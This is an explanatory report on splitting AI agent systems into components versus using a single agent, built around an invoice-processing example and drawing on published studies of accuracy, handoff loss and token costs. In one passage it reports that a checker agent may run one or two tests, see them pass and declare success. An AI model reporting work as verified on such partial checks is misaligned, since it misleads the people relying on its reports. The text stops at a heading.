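1. The company writes down what the reader receives and returns. It receives an email thread with attachments, and returns a supplier number, an order number, an invoice number and an amount. The description also says whether the amount includes tax and what the reader returns when it can't find a figure.
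2. An engineer keeps a test set of stored threads with known right answers, and adds a thread whenever the reader fails in a new way.
3. A new version that passes these tests runs beside the old one on real invoices. Both versions produce a record, but only the old version's record goes to the matcher.
4. The company switches to the new version, perhaps for 5% of invoices at first, and logs which version handled each one.
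5. It keeps the old model, prompt and code together so that it can go back.

In the third step, an employee only needs to examine the invoices on which the old and new versions' records differ. If the old reader is right on 98% of invoices and the new one on 99%, that is at most 30 invoices in 1,000. This comparison won't reveal a mistake that both versions make in the same way. A new payer needs a dummy payment tool during this step, because two live payers would pay every supplier twice.

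Going back to the old reader can be difficult. If engineers have since adjusted the matcher to suit the new reader, the old one may no longer work with it. The company also can't go back to a hosted model that its provider has withdrawn.

### Nine tests or 27?

Suppose the company has three candidate versions each of the reader, the matcher and the payer. These make 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible systems, but only nine component versions. The company would like to test those nine separately and combine the best of each. With ten components instead of three, there would be 59,049 possible systems but only 30 component versions to test.

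Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, set out conditions under which this shortcut finds the best system. Let pᵢ(k, r) be how well component i performs with version k when r describes the rest of the system. The first condition is that if

pᵢ(k, r) ≥ pᵢ(k′, r)

for one choice of r, the same holds for every other choice. The best reader is then the best whichever matcher follows it. The second condition is that replacing a version with a better one never makes another component perform worse. The success of the whole system must also depend only on how well the components perform, and rise as they improve. Chen, Davis and colleagues state these conditions task by task and acknowledge that they don't always hold.

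When they do hold, component tests can reveal improvements that whole-system tests miss. In one of their experiments, the first component found an entry in a table of 200, and the second solved the problem in that entry, such as 48 + (10.9 > 10.11), where a true comparison counts as 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry but got the comparison wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro always got the comparison right but was poor at finding the entry. When Claude found the entry and Gemini solved the problem, the system answered every question correctly.

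A search that changed one component at a time and judged each change by the final answer got stuck well short of this. Suppose the system starts with Gemini as the finder and Claude as the solver. Replacing only the finder still gives a wrong answer because Claude gets the comparison wrong, and replacing only the solver doesn't help because Gemini has found the wrong entry.

In six tests, choosing models separately for each component improved accuracy by 5% to 70% over using one model throughout. The models date from 2024, and the table task was synthetic, so a company is unlikely to see gains near the top of that range.

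### How components come to depend on each other

The nine tests can mislead when one component compensates for another's faults. Suppose the old reader leaves out the 20% tax and passes on £1,400 for a £1,680 invoice. Somebody noticed the error in the ledger and told the matcher to add the tax. A new reader that correctly reports £1,680 will do better on its own tests, but the matcher will add 20% again and draft an entry for £2,016. This breaks the second condition, because improving the reader made the matcher's results worse.

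A component can also depend on what another one omits. Suppose the old reader usually leaves the amount blank when it's unsure, and the matcher sends blanks to an employee. The new reader makes fewer mistakes but tends to guess. If no code checks the amounts, and the matcher catches half of the wrong ones, the results for 10,000 invoices might be:

| | Old reader | New reader |
|---|---|---|
| Amount left blank | 180 | 10 |
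| Wrong amount | 20 | 90 |
| All failures | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong payments | 10 | 45 |

The new reader scores 99% on its component test and the old one scores 98%, but the company makes more than four times as many wrong payments with the new one. The test should have scored blanks and wrong amounts separately.

Changes in phrasing create similar problems when components exchange ordinary language. The matcher may have learned from examples in its prompt to stop when the reader writes "amount to be confirmed". If the new reader writes "provisional total", the matcher may carry on. Fixed fields prevent this failure but not the tax error, because £1,400 and £1,680 are both valid amounts.

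Each component passes its work only to the next one, so the company could test the nine reader–matcher pairs and the nine matcher–payer pairs, 18 in all. It would usually take less work to choose the components using the nine component tests, then compare the winning combination with the current system on complete runs. If the result is disappointing, the pair tests can help find the reason.

Within a single agent, a replacement model can also pick up the old model's habits from the text it inherits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed an agent's model partway through a series of related shopping, travel-planning or web-search tasks and gave the new model the old one's history, including its reasoning and tool calls. Strong models generally did worse with a weak model's history than with their own, while weak models generally did better with a strong model's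 history.

Earlier mistakes don't fully explain this, because the pattern remained when Choi and colleagues compared only runs in which both histories had the same successes and failures. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned its budget and checked its work more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model.

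Summarising the history helped when the new model was stronger, and hurt when it was weaker. The scores here are the average share of the remaining tasks that the new model completed:

| Change of model | Full history | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6% | 14.7% |

Even with the summary, the larger model did worse than it did with its own history. An engineer who tests a new model by having it continue a single agent's saved runs may therefore underestimate it. With either design, the invoice company can avoid most of this problem by starting each invoice in a fresh context.

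### Small models for narrow jobs

A component with a narrow job may not need a large model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), a position paper from Nvidia, argues that most calls in agent systems are repetitive and use only a small part of what a general model can do. Ordinary code often processes the output, so a model trained to produce one format reliably may be more useful than one that can produce many.

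"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" defines a model as small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, this covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The paper estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Further training for a particular job takes only a few hours on a graphics processor, so a company could correct a small model's behaviour overnight.

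The invoice company could follow the paper's conversion procedure to replace its reader with a small model. It would log the reader's calls, remove sensitive data such as bank details, group similar requests, and train the small model on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, repeating the process as new kinds of invoice arrived. Because the logs would also contain the old reader's mistakes, the company should train only on records that later proved correct.

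One objection is that a large model will understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues reply that extra training can close the gap, and that agent systems break work into subtasks too simple to need broad understanding. Their reply depends on how well the work is divided. Deciding whether an extra £2,700 is plausibly freight may still be hard, however narrow the matcher's job is.

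They accept another objection, about cost. A provider can keep a large shared model busy with requests from many customers, whereas the company's own small invoice-reading model might sit idle for most of the day. Suppose the small model costs a twentieth as much per invoice when its server is always busy. If the server is busy only 5% of the time, the saving disappears, even before counting the cost of the staff who maintain the model.

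Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could handle 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle, three open-source agent systems. They based these figures on what each system uses its model for, without replacing any of the calls. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends using small models by default and larger ones for the hardest cases. This requires a way to recognise hard cases, and a small model that misreads an invoice with high confidence won't pass it to a larger one.

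Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, provide some measurements. In January, they tested an orchestrator with three subagents, which searched the web, ran code and read files. They compared it with single agents that called the tools directly. All the models came from the Qwen3 family. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the orchestrator or the single agent reasoned explicitly before acting:

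| Benchmark | Split system, 8 billion parameters | Single agent, 8 billion | Single agent, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that need tools) | 23.0 | 21.8 | 23.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6 | 45.5 | 60.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 55.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 |
| MuSiQue (facts from several documents) | 14.0 | 13.0 | 15.0 |
| HLE (expert-level questions) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

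The small split system roughly matched the large single agent on most of these. It solved six more of the 60 mathematics problems, but the subagents didn't contribute to this lead, because the orchestrator solved the problems without calling them.

The GAIA experiments are more informative about replacement. With an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that reasoned explicitly, the system scored 23.0% with 1.7-billion-parameter subagents, 23.0% with 8-billion and 23.6% with 32-billion. The highest and lowest scores differ by one question out of 165. Without explicit reasoning in the orchestrator, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%, so weak subagents lowered the score more when the orchestrator planned badly.

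Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator's capacity matters most. Their results support this more strongly for its reasoning than for its size. Turning on the orchestrator's reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter system's score from 12.7% to 23.0%, and they report that a larger orchestrator helped less. In one comparison, with reasoning on everywhere and the same subagents, the 32-billion-parameter orchestrator scored lower than the 8-billion one (21.2% against 24.8%).

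A company with a research system like this could try a cheap model in its search subagent first, but should test a new orchestrator much more thoroughly. However, the results come from one family of fairly weak models. The invoice company's orchestrator is also only a script, so its closest equivalent to the research system's orchestrator is probably the matcher, which judges whether the documents agree.

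### Who maintains the components

Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the IT company Cognizant, argues in *Agent-Oriented vs. Centralized Agentic Harnesses in Enterprise AI* (2026) that splitting a system lets teams in a large company own and improve separate agents in parallel, whereas a central system forces everyone to work in one place. If a model's price rises or its quality falls, a team can change one agent's configuration and rerun its tests. Each agent can also have a backup model from another supplier.

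The post promotes neuro-san, Cognizant's own framework for multi-agent systems, and gives no measurements. The arrangement is plausible for the invoice company, where the accounts team could own the reader, the purchasing team the matcher and the finance team the payer. But the accounts team could then correct the reader's tax error while the purchasing team's matcher still added tax, and both teams' tests would pass even though the system as a whole was wrong. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the handoffs and for testing the whole system.

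Few studies have measured the effects of replacing a component. *LatBridge* (2026) replaces models in systems whose agents exchange internal numerical representations instead of text. It relies on controlled experiments because, it reports, no existing method provides a suitable direct baseline for replacing an agent's model. The other experiments described here compared combinations of models or changed the model in a single agent. They measured accuracy, and in some cases speed or cost, but not how long engineers spent on a replacement or how often they had to repair a neighbouring component.

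Extra maintenance is a drawback of splitting a system. A new model may need different instructions from the old one, so upgrading three components can mean revising and testing three prompts. If the orchestrator is an agent, its description of each specialist must stay accurate, or it will send work to the wrong specialist. Anthropic reports that some teams spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that better prompting of a single agent worked equally well.

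Upgrading a single agent can be as simple as changing the model name and running one set of tests. With three candidate models, the company would test three complete systems. But it would have to use one model for every task, so it would have to compromise if a model read invoices better but matched them worse. The split system avoids that compromise only if the company is willing to use different models for different components. If it always upgrades all three components to the same new model, it maintains three prompts and three test sets without using the flexibility they allow.

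## What splitting does to accuracy and cost

Splitting the invoice company's system can raise or lower how often it gets a payment right. A model makes more mistakes as its context fills, and splitting gives each component a shorter context. But each handoff can lose information that a later component needs. Whether accuracy improves overall depends on how long the task is, how much each step relies on earlier ones and what the handoffs preserve.

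### Decisions that parallel agents can't see

In June 2025, Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, published a well-known argument against splitting, *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). It describes a hypothetical orchestrator that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The orchestrator assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first mistakenly builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a final agent has to combine the two.

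The orchestrator could send both subagents the user's original request, but that may leave out important details it learned from later conversation or its own tool calls. Yan therefore recommends sharing full traces. Sharing traces doesn't help two subagents that work at the same time, because neither can see what the other is doing. They may draw the bird and the background in clashing styles. Each subagent has chosen a style that nobody specified, which is what Yan means by "actions carry implicit decisions".

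Something similar could happen if a supplier accidentally sent two invoices for one £1,400 order and two copies of the company's system processed them at the same moment. Each copy would find the order unpaid and pay for it. A single agent that handled the invoices in turn would have the first payment in its context when it reached the second invoice. The company can prevent the double payment with ordinary code that locks an order while one copy works on it. It's much harder to write code that prevents conflicts in visual style, or among the hundreds of small choices in a computer program.

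Yan's default is a single agent that does one thing at a time. If the task is too long for its context, another model compresses the history into the main events and decisions, which he admits is hard to get right. He objects less to subagents that only answer questions, as Claude Code's usually did at the time, because they make no changes that could conflict.

Yan's evidence is mostly experience, and the post has no measurements. He cites coding tools from 2024, many of which had a large model describe a change and a small model edit the file. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description. Yan expected his conclusions to change as the field advanced. His advice to share full traces also conflicts with the security design described earlier, which keeps the text of suppliers' emails away from the matcher.

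### When a fresh context is worth a handoff

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, put the two effects into one mathematical model. Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, handling one transaction per step. They chose these values to be plausible and didn't measure them:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Number of steps in the task | Varies |
| c₀ | Length of the task statement | 1,000 tokens |
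| k | Tokens each step adds to the context | 400 |
| s | Length of the summary passed at a handoff | 300 tokens |
| λ | Growth in error per token of context | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| h | Handoff loss | 0.02 |

The model assumes that a task succeeds only if every step does, and that steps fail independently. It measures the loss at each step as −log p, where p is the probability that the step succeeds, so that losses add up over a task. When the loss is small, it nearly equals the step's failure rate. A handoff loss of 0.02 therefore means that each handoff reduces the system's reliability by about 2%.

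At step t, a single agent has c₀ + kt tokens in its context. Now suppose a new agent takes over at every step, starting from its predecessor's summary. It has only c₀ + s + k tokens. If error grows in a straight line with context, the single agent's extra loss at step t is

λ(k(t − 1) − s).

Adding this up from the second step to the last, and subtracting the cost of L − 1 handoffs, gives the advantage of splitting:

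D(L) = (L − 1)(½λkL − λs − h).

The crossover depth is the shortest task for which D is positive, so that the split system succeeds more often. For tasks of at least two steps it is

L* = ⌊2(h + λs)/(λk)⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With the values in the table, the fraction is 2 × 0.0215/0.002, or 21.5, so the crossover comes at 22 steps. It comes earlier if errors grow faster with context or each step adds more text, and later if handoffs lose more.

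Suppose instead that the error curve is flat, meaning that the agent is as accurate with a full context as with an empty one. Then λ is zero, and the advantage of splitting becomes −(L − 1)h. A fresh context prevents no errors, but handoffs still lose information, so splitting can't beat a single agent at any length and only matches it if the handoffs are perfect. Anchan and Sen prove that this holds however many steps each agent does.

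Handing off after every step is also wasteful when the curve does rise. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is roughly √(2h/(λk)), which is about 4.5 here. The model gives these success rates for agents that each handle one step or five:

| Steps in the task | Single agent | New agent every step | New agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
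| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |

When each agent does five steps, splitting is already slightly ahead at 10 steps in total, so the crossover at 22 steps applies only when each agent does one step.

The accuracy benefit comes from shortening the context, which a single agent can also do by writing itself a summary every few steps and clearing everything else. It then incurs the same handoff loss as a series of separate agents. In this model, accuracy is therefore a reason to manage context, but not a reason to use several agents in particular.

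A handoff loses nothing important if it contains everything the next agent needs. MAKER, a system that Anchan and Sen discuss, took a million steps to solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs, and made no errors. It used a separate agent for each step and gave each one the position of every disk. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing information at each handoff would have left it almost no chance of finishing. Most office tasks have no such complete description to pass on, so somebody has to decide what to leave out.

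### Measuring the error curve

Whether the error rate rises with context length can depend on what counts as an error. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, 100 arithmetic problems preceded by varying amounts of irrelevant text. It got the wrong number in 5.5% of cases with about 100 tokens of context and 6% with about 63,000. They also told it to put the answer on a separate line in a fixed format. The share of responses without that line rose from zero to 25.5%, though most of those still had the correct number.

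Splitting this task makes sense if the system rejects answers in the wrong format, but not if it reads only the number. Developers could first try repeating the format instruction next to the question. Anchan and Sen suggest that this would flatten the curve, but they didn't test it.

The main experiment used a ledger task in which the agent needs information from earlier steps. Each ledger starts with a balance of 50,000, and each transaction changes it. Some transactions release a hold or reverse a payment from three to twelve steps earlier, identified only by its reference number. The agent has to find the amount in its context or, after a handoff, in the note from its predecessor. Administrative text brings each transaction to about 400 tokens.

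The experiment went like this:

1. Anchan and Sen ran gpt-oss-20b as a single agent and recorded how often it failed at each context length. The failure rate rose from 2.7% per step below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000.
2. They estimated the handoff loss on 100 other ledgers. The model did twelve transactions, then did the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. After subtracting the benefit of the shorter context, they put the loss at 0.036 per handoff.
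3. They used these two measurements to predict how often each system would succeed. The split system would start a new agent every five transactions, with a note containing the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions.
4. They compared the predictions with runs of both systems on the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths.

The predicted crossover was at 10 steps. A run counted as a success if the agents got every transaction right and carried the balance forward correctly in every note. Percentage fees didn't count, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong.

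| Steps | Single agent, predicted | Split system, predicted | Single agent, observed | Split system, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 61% | 50% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 27% | 6% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 11% |

Judged only on the final balance, the single agent succeeded on 49%, 4% and 0% of ledgers at the three lengths, and the split system succeeded on 64%, 18% and 10%. The split system's lead is probably not luck, since it held at every length and under both scoring methods.

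The result is a weaker test of the crossover formula. All three ledger lengths are above the predicted crossover, so the experiment never tested the model's prediction that a single agent wins on short ledgers. The crossover estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 6 to 27 steps, and the estimated handoff loss is compatible with zero. Anchan and Sen finalised their method of analysis only after finishing the runs, so the close match with the predictions is less convincing than it would be if they had fixed the method in advance.

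The experiment tested one model with 20 billion parameters on one task, with little room to reason at each step. A stronger model would probably have a flatter curve and a later crossover. A company with a real ledger would use ordinary code for the arithmetic.

When Anchan and Sen allowed longer notes, the average length rose from 137 tokens to 255 and the estimated handoff loss fell from 0.077 to 0.015. In their model, a builder should lengthen the note until the disadvantage of adding another token of context equals the benefit of losing less information.

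### Comparing systems that think equally long

A split system often generates more text than a single agent, and generating more text usually improves answers. Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled for this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by giving both kinds of system the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning before it answers.

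They also have a theoretical argument for single agents. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents in a split system pass on. If the agents derive M from C, a theorem called the data processing inequality guarantees that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anything the matcher could work out from the reader's record, somebody with the original emails could work out as well. A perfect reasoner would therefore do at least as well with C as with M.

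Real models aren't perfect reasoners, and they may miss something in a long context that they would notice in a short message, so a split system can outperform a single agent. The theorem also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C, but a subagent can add new information by searching a database the single agent never opened.

In the experiments, four models answered questions that required several facts, such as using a company to find a person and then the person to find a place. These are the average percentages of correct answers for the single agent and two of the five multi-agent designs. In the sequential design, a planner divides the question into steps for a series of workers. In a debate, two agents answer separately and then criticise each other's answers.

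| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential agents | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, the models produced almost no useful reasoning, so Tran and Kiela give little weight to that row. With more tokens, the single agent did about as well as the best alternative or better, and used less of its token allowance.

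One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, where it did better in a debate than as a standard single agent at every limit from 500 tokens up. Asking the single agent to consider different interpretations before answering closed a little over half of that gap on average.

On 1,175 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential system correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong, and the reverse happened on 124. The sequential system considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had overlooked, but more often led it away from the question.

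Tran and Kiela then damaged the context to see whether the ranking would reverse. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential system was clearly better when they replaced 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences didn't reverse the ranking.

The questions involved no tools and little accumulated material, so they are close to the flat-curve case, in which a single agent should perform better. They are a weaker test of an agent that has been reading documents for an hour.

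### Which tasks gain and which lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested tasks that do involve tools. They compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs, using up to nine models on each of six benchmarks. The designs differed in whether an orchestrator directed the agents and whether the agents could talk to each other. The changes here are relative to the single agent's average score:

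| Benchmark | Work | Worst design | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | −35% | +9.2% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | −11% | +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at a computer's command line | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

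The finance gain is large in absolute terms too, from 34.9% of tasks to 63.1%. A single agent worked through news and company filings one after another and didn't examine any of them deeply enough. Several agents could examine different sources at the same time, and an orchestrator could combine their findings.

PlanCraft has no such parallel work. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall in three turns. The orchestrated team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Only the third agent was needed, because looking up a recipe takes a moment and every agent could already see the inventory.

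Kim and colleagues gave each system the same maximum number of turns in total, so each member of a team had fewer turns than the single agent. This makes the efficiency comparison fair, but it penalises teams on tasks where one agent needs many turns in a row. A builder who pays for more turns might see smaller losses than 39% to 70%.

They also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once the single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less room for improvement while the coordination overhead stays the same. The averages mostly fit this pattern, although the best multi-agent design on Workbench still improved slightly on a single agent that scored 62.9%. The statistical model behind the 45% figure explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, so the figure is a reason to be sceptical of a proposed split, not a rule. The small differences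 on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified mean very little, since each system attempted only 20 tasks.

The work also has to be divided well. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a set of 588 questions that should suit a split system. Each question contains long tables of share prices and several investors' trades. The system has to work out when each investor could have reached a certain profit, then say who reached it first or last. One investor's profit doesn't depend on another's, so different agents can do those calculations.

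The comparison was with a single model that answered five times and took the most common answer. GPT-5 got 57.0% right this way. Jwalapuram and colleagues then designed a split by hand:

1. One agent turns the question into a structured description of the investors, trades and target.
2. For each investor, an extraction agent finds the relevant prices in the tables.
3. A calculation agent works only from those extracts.
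4. Ordinary code starts the agents in parallel, compares their results and picks the winner.

With this design, GPT-5 got 96.5% right. The smaller GPT-OSS-120B improved from 26.1% to 36.1%. GPT-4o hardly improved because it often made mistakes in the individual calculations, which a cleaner context didn't fix.

Jwalapuram and colleagues also tried automated frameworks, which use software to design the team of agents. These gained at most 6.6 percentage points over the single model, and where the gain was significant, they cost 1.9 to 5 times as much. Many of the resulting teams didn't really divide the work. In one framework, GPT-5 agents all agreed immediately more than 90% of the time, and giving them the same generic role worked slightly better than making them specialists. In another framework, meant to discover good designs, half of the 14 final designs ran one prompt three times and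 combined the answers.

The result from the hand-built split is the strongest evidence here that splitting can greatly improve accuracy. But the test favoured splitting, because the same people designed the questions and the split. Some of the improvement may also have come from using code to direct the work and make the final comparison, which a builder can do with a single agent too.

### Tokens and money

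Anthropic published results for its research system in June 2025, the day after Yan's post appeared. The system, which had Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched through them slowly and failed.

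Anthropic's multi-agent systems also typically used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about 4 times). In a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% therefore combines the effects of splitting and of using more tokens. Anthropic would reply that a single agent couldn't have used those tokens as well, because they wouldn't all have fitted usefully in one context.

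By January 2026, Anthropic was reporting that splitting work among several agents usually takes 3 to 10 times as many tokens as using a single agent for equivalent tasks. Token use rises because each agent needs its own copy of background material, and the agents exchange messages and write summaries for each other.

The ledger experiment had the opposite result. At 100 steps, the single agent read about 2.0 million input tokens per ledger and the split system about 0.2 million. A model reads its whole context again each time it produces an output, so the single agent's total input is

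c₀L + kL(L + 1)/2.

In the experiment, c₀ was 197 and k was 398, which gives 2.03 million tokens read over 100 steps. Doubling the length of a long task roughly quadruples the number of tokens read. In the split system, each agent started again with a short context after five steps, so the total grew only in proportion to the number of steps.

The findings differ mainly because the agents repeated different amounts of work. Each ledger agent read only its own five transactions and a short note. Research subagents may each need the same background, and Anthropic found that vague instructions led some of them to run identical searches. Subagents also do extra searching, which is often why they are used. Splitting a long task into a chain with short handoffs can lower its cost, but using a team of agents to explore one question will usually cost more.

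The tenfold difference in reading doesn't mean a tenfold difference in price. Many providers charge less for text that a model has read in an earlier call, which lowers the single agent's cost. Output usually costs more per token than input, and at 20 steps the split system wrote about twice as much output, mostly in handoff notes. By 100 steps the two wrote about the same amount, because the single agent wrote longer reasoning as its context filled.

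On the questions about investors, Anchan and Sen report that the GPT-5 runs cost $555 for the hand-built split and $478 for the single model. The split cost 16% more and scored 39.5 percentage points higher. But the single model answered each question five times, so the cost gap would be larger against a model that answered once.

Running agents in parallel doesn't always save time either. Anthropic cut its research system's time on complex questions by up to 90%, compared with an earlier version, by running subagents in parallel and having each one run its searches in parallel. But Anthropic says multi-agent systems often take longer overall than single agents because they do much more work.

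### Where to divide the work

Anthropic's January 2026 guidance describes three situations in which several agents consistently did better than one. They are judgements from its own systems and its customers', without published measurements:

| Situation | Example | What to try first with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| A subtask fills the context with material the rest of the task doesn't need | Looking up a customer's order history while diagnosing a fault | Summarise old material and remove it |
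| Parts of the task can proceed independently | Researching markets in Asia and in Europe | Run several searches at once |
| One agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions | More than 40 tools spread over three business platforms | Let the agent search for tools when it needs them |

Anthropic says that letting an agent search for tools can reduce token use by up to 85%, and recommends considering it before a split.

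Anthropic recommends dividing work by context, so that the agent that builds a feature also writes its tests, and a different agent handles a different feature. Teams often divide by type of work instead, such as writing, testing and reviewing the same software, but these jobs share too much context to separate well. In one of Anthropic's experiments with roles like these, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

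An agent that only checks finished work is an exception, because it needs the result and the criteria but not the history. Anthropic warns that such a checker may run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success, so its instructions should require it to run the full set of tests.

The invoice company's reader, matcher and payer divide the work by type. Anthropic's advice suggests that it would be more accurate to have one agent handle a whole invoice, then start the next with a fresh context. Invoices rarely depend on each other, so starting fresh loses almost no useful information. Processing sixty invoices in one context would be much less accurate. With three steps per invoice and the ledger example's illustrative values, the agent would have about 73,000 tokens in its context by the last step and would fail at that step about 31% of the time.

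Dividing each invoice among three components, by contrast, lowers accuracy, because over only three steps the fresh contexts help less than the handoffs hurt. With the same values, a single agent would succeed on 96.8% of invoices and the three components on 93.2%. The company might accept the lower accuracy in return for tighter permissions, but it could also narrow the gap. If a better record cut the handoff loss from 0.02 to 0.002, the three components would succeed on 96.7% of invoices, almost the same as the single agent. The company can measure the loss from its own record by running the matcher twice on a few hundred stored invoices, once with the reader's record and once with the whole email thread.

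## What changes as base models get stronger

How much information is lost in handoffs and how much a fresh context helps both depend on the model, so a split that is worthwhile this year may not be next year. Many engineers expect, with good reason, that stronger models will make most splits unnecessary.

Builders adopted many splits to compensate for weaknesses in the models. They gave searching to a subagent because a long context confused the main agent, divided forty tools among several agents because a single agent kept choosing the wrong tool, and added a planner because the model started work without a plan. These weaknesses have been shrinking. Once a weakness is gone, the split brings no benefit, but the handoffs still lose information and the extra prompts still need maintenance. A company that spends months designing a team of agents around today's model may therefore have to remove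 those agents soon.

In its January 2026 guidance, Anthropic suggests that agents start to struggle at around 15 to 20 tools, but adds that such thresholds will shift as models improve. It also reports that strong orchestrators such as Claude Opus 4.5 can increasingly judge their subagents' work themselves, which makes a separate verifier less necessary.

### Compaction and tool search

Compaction lets one agent keep working after its context would otherwise have filled up. When the context nears a set size, the software has a model summarise the history, then replaces the history with the summary. The summary might record the goal, the completed work, the figures found so far with their sources, and the remaining work. An agent partway through sixty invoices could reduce each finished invoice to one line.

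A summary, like a handoff, can leave out something the agent needs later. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, tested compaction with seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks. Their agents rewrote a short working memory after every step, which kept the prompts small but raised the cost per task by 22% to 77%. Average accuracy changed by at most two points, though compaction made the weaker models give up less often on the longest tasks.

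Compaction also made agents repeat work. GPT-5.5 normally answered one question about stock exchanges in five to seven calls. With compaction, it recorded the same answer by its ninth call, then spent about 300 more actions checking it. Rewriting the memory less often would probably reduce such problems, because each rewrite can lose information.

Tool search helps when an agent has too many tools. Normally, the software puts a description of every tool into the context before the agent starts. With tool search, the agent starts with a tool that searches a catalogue. If it has to change a customer's address, for example, it searches for a way to do that, and the software adds only the matching descriptions to the context. One agent can then work across several business platforms without an orchestrator to pick the right specialist.

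The invoice company has only five tools, so it would gain almost nothing from tool search. A company with forty tools would still need a gateway, because tool search changes which tools an agent sees without changing what it is allowed to do.

### Smaller gains from teams

The best-known evidence that splitting matters less with better models comes from Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*. They ran three existing multi-agent frameworks with Gemini 2.0 Flash and compared the scores with those the frameworks' developers had published for ChatGPT. In two, agents with different roles write a program together. In the third, several agents debate the answer to a mathematics problem.

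| Framework and test | ChatGPT, single | ChatGPT, team | Gemini 2.0 Flash, single | Gemini 2.0 Flash, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT on HumanEval (programming) | 67.0% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| Self-collaboration on MBPP (programming) | 52.2% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| Debate on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77% | 85% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

The teams gained between 8 and 21 percentage points with ChatGPT, but only 1 to 3 with Gemini. Part of this drop in gains was inevitable, because a model that already gets 94% right has little room to improve. But the teams also corrected a smaller share of the single model's errors. The share fell from 63% to 31% on HumanEval and from 33% to 6% on MBPP.

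Gao and colleagues did not rerun the ChatGPT experiments, which weakens the comparison because small differences in prompts or scoring could affect the gap. In a more direct test, they switched from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, and both designs solved more problems. The number of problems that only the team solved stayed about the same, as did the number that only the single agent solved. The team's lead is the difference between those two numbers, so it hardly changed.

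The team also stayed consistently ahead on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, but to do so it read about 220 times as many tokens as the single agent and wrote 11 times as many.

A team can lose an answer it has already found. In one of the debates, a solver correctly arrived at 55. The summariser then told the next round that the solvers' results were inconsistent, without passing on the full solutions, and the same solver changed its answer to 28. A single agent would still have had its original working in its context.

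*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single command-line agent with a planner and executor that used the same model and tools. Adding the planner made weaker models slightly more accurate, but it made almost no difference with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Longer tasks move the target

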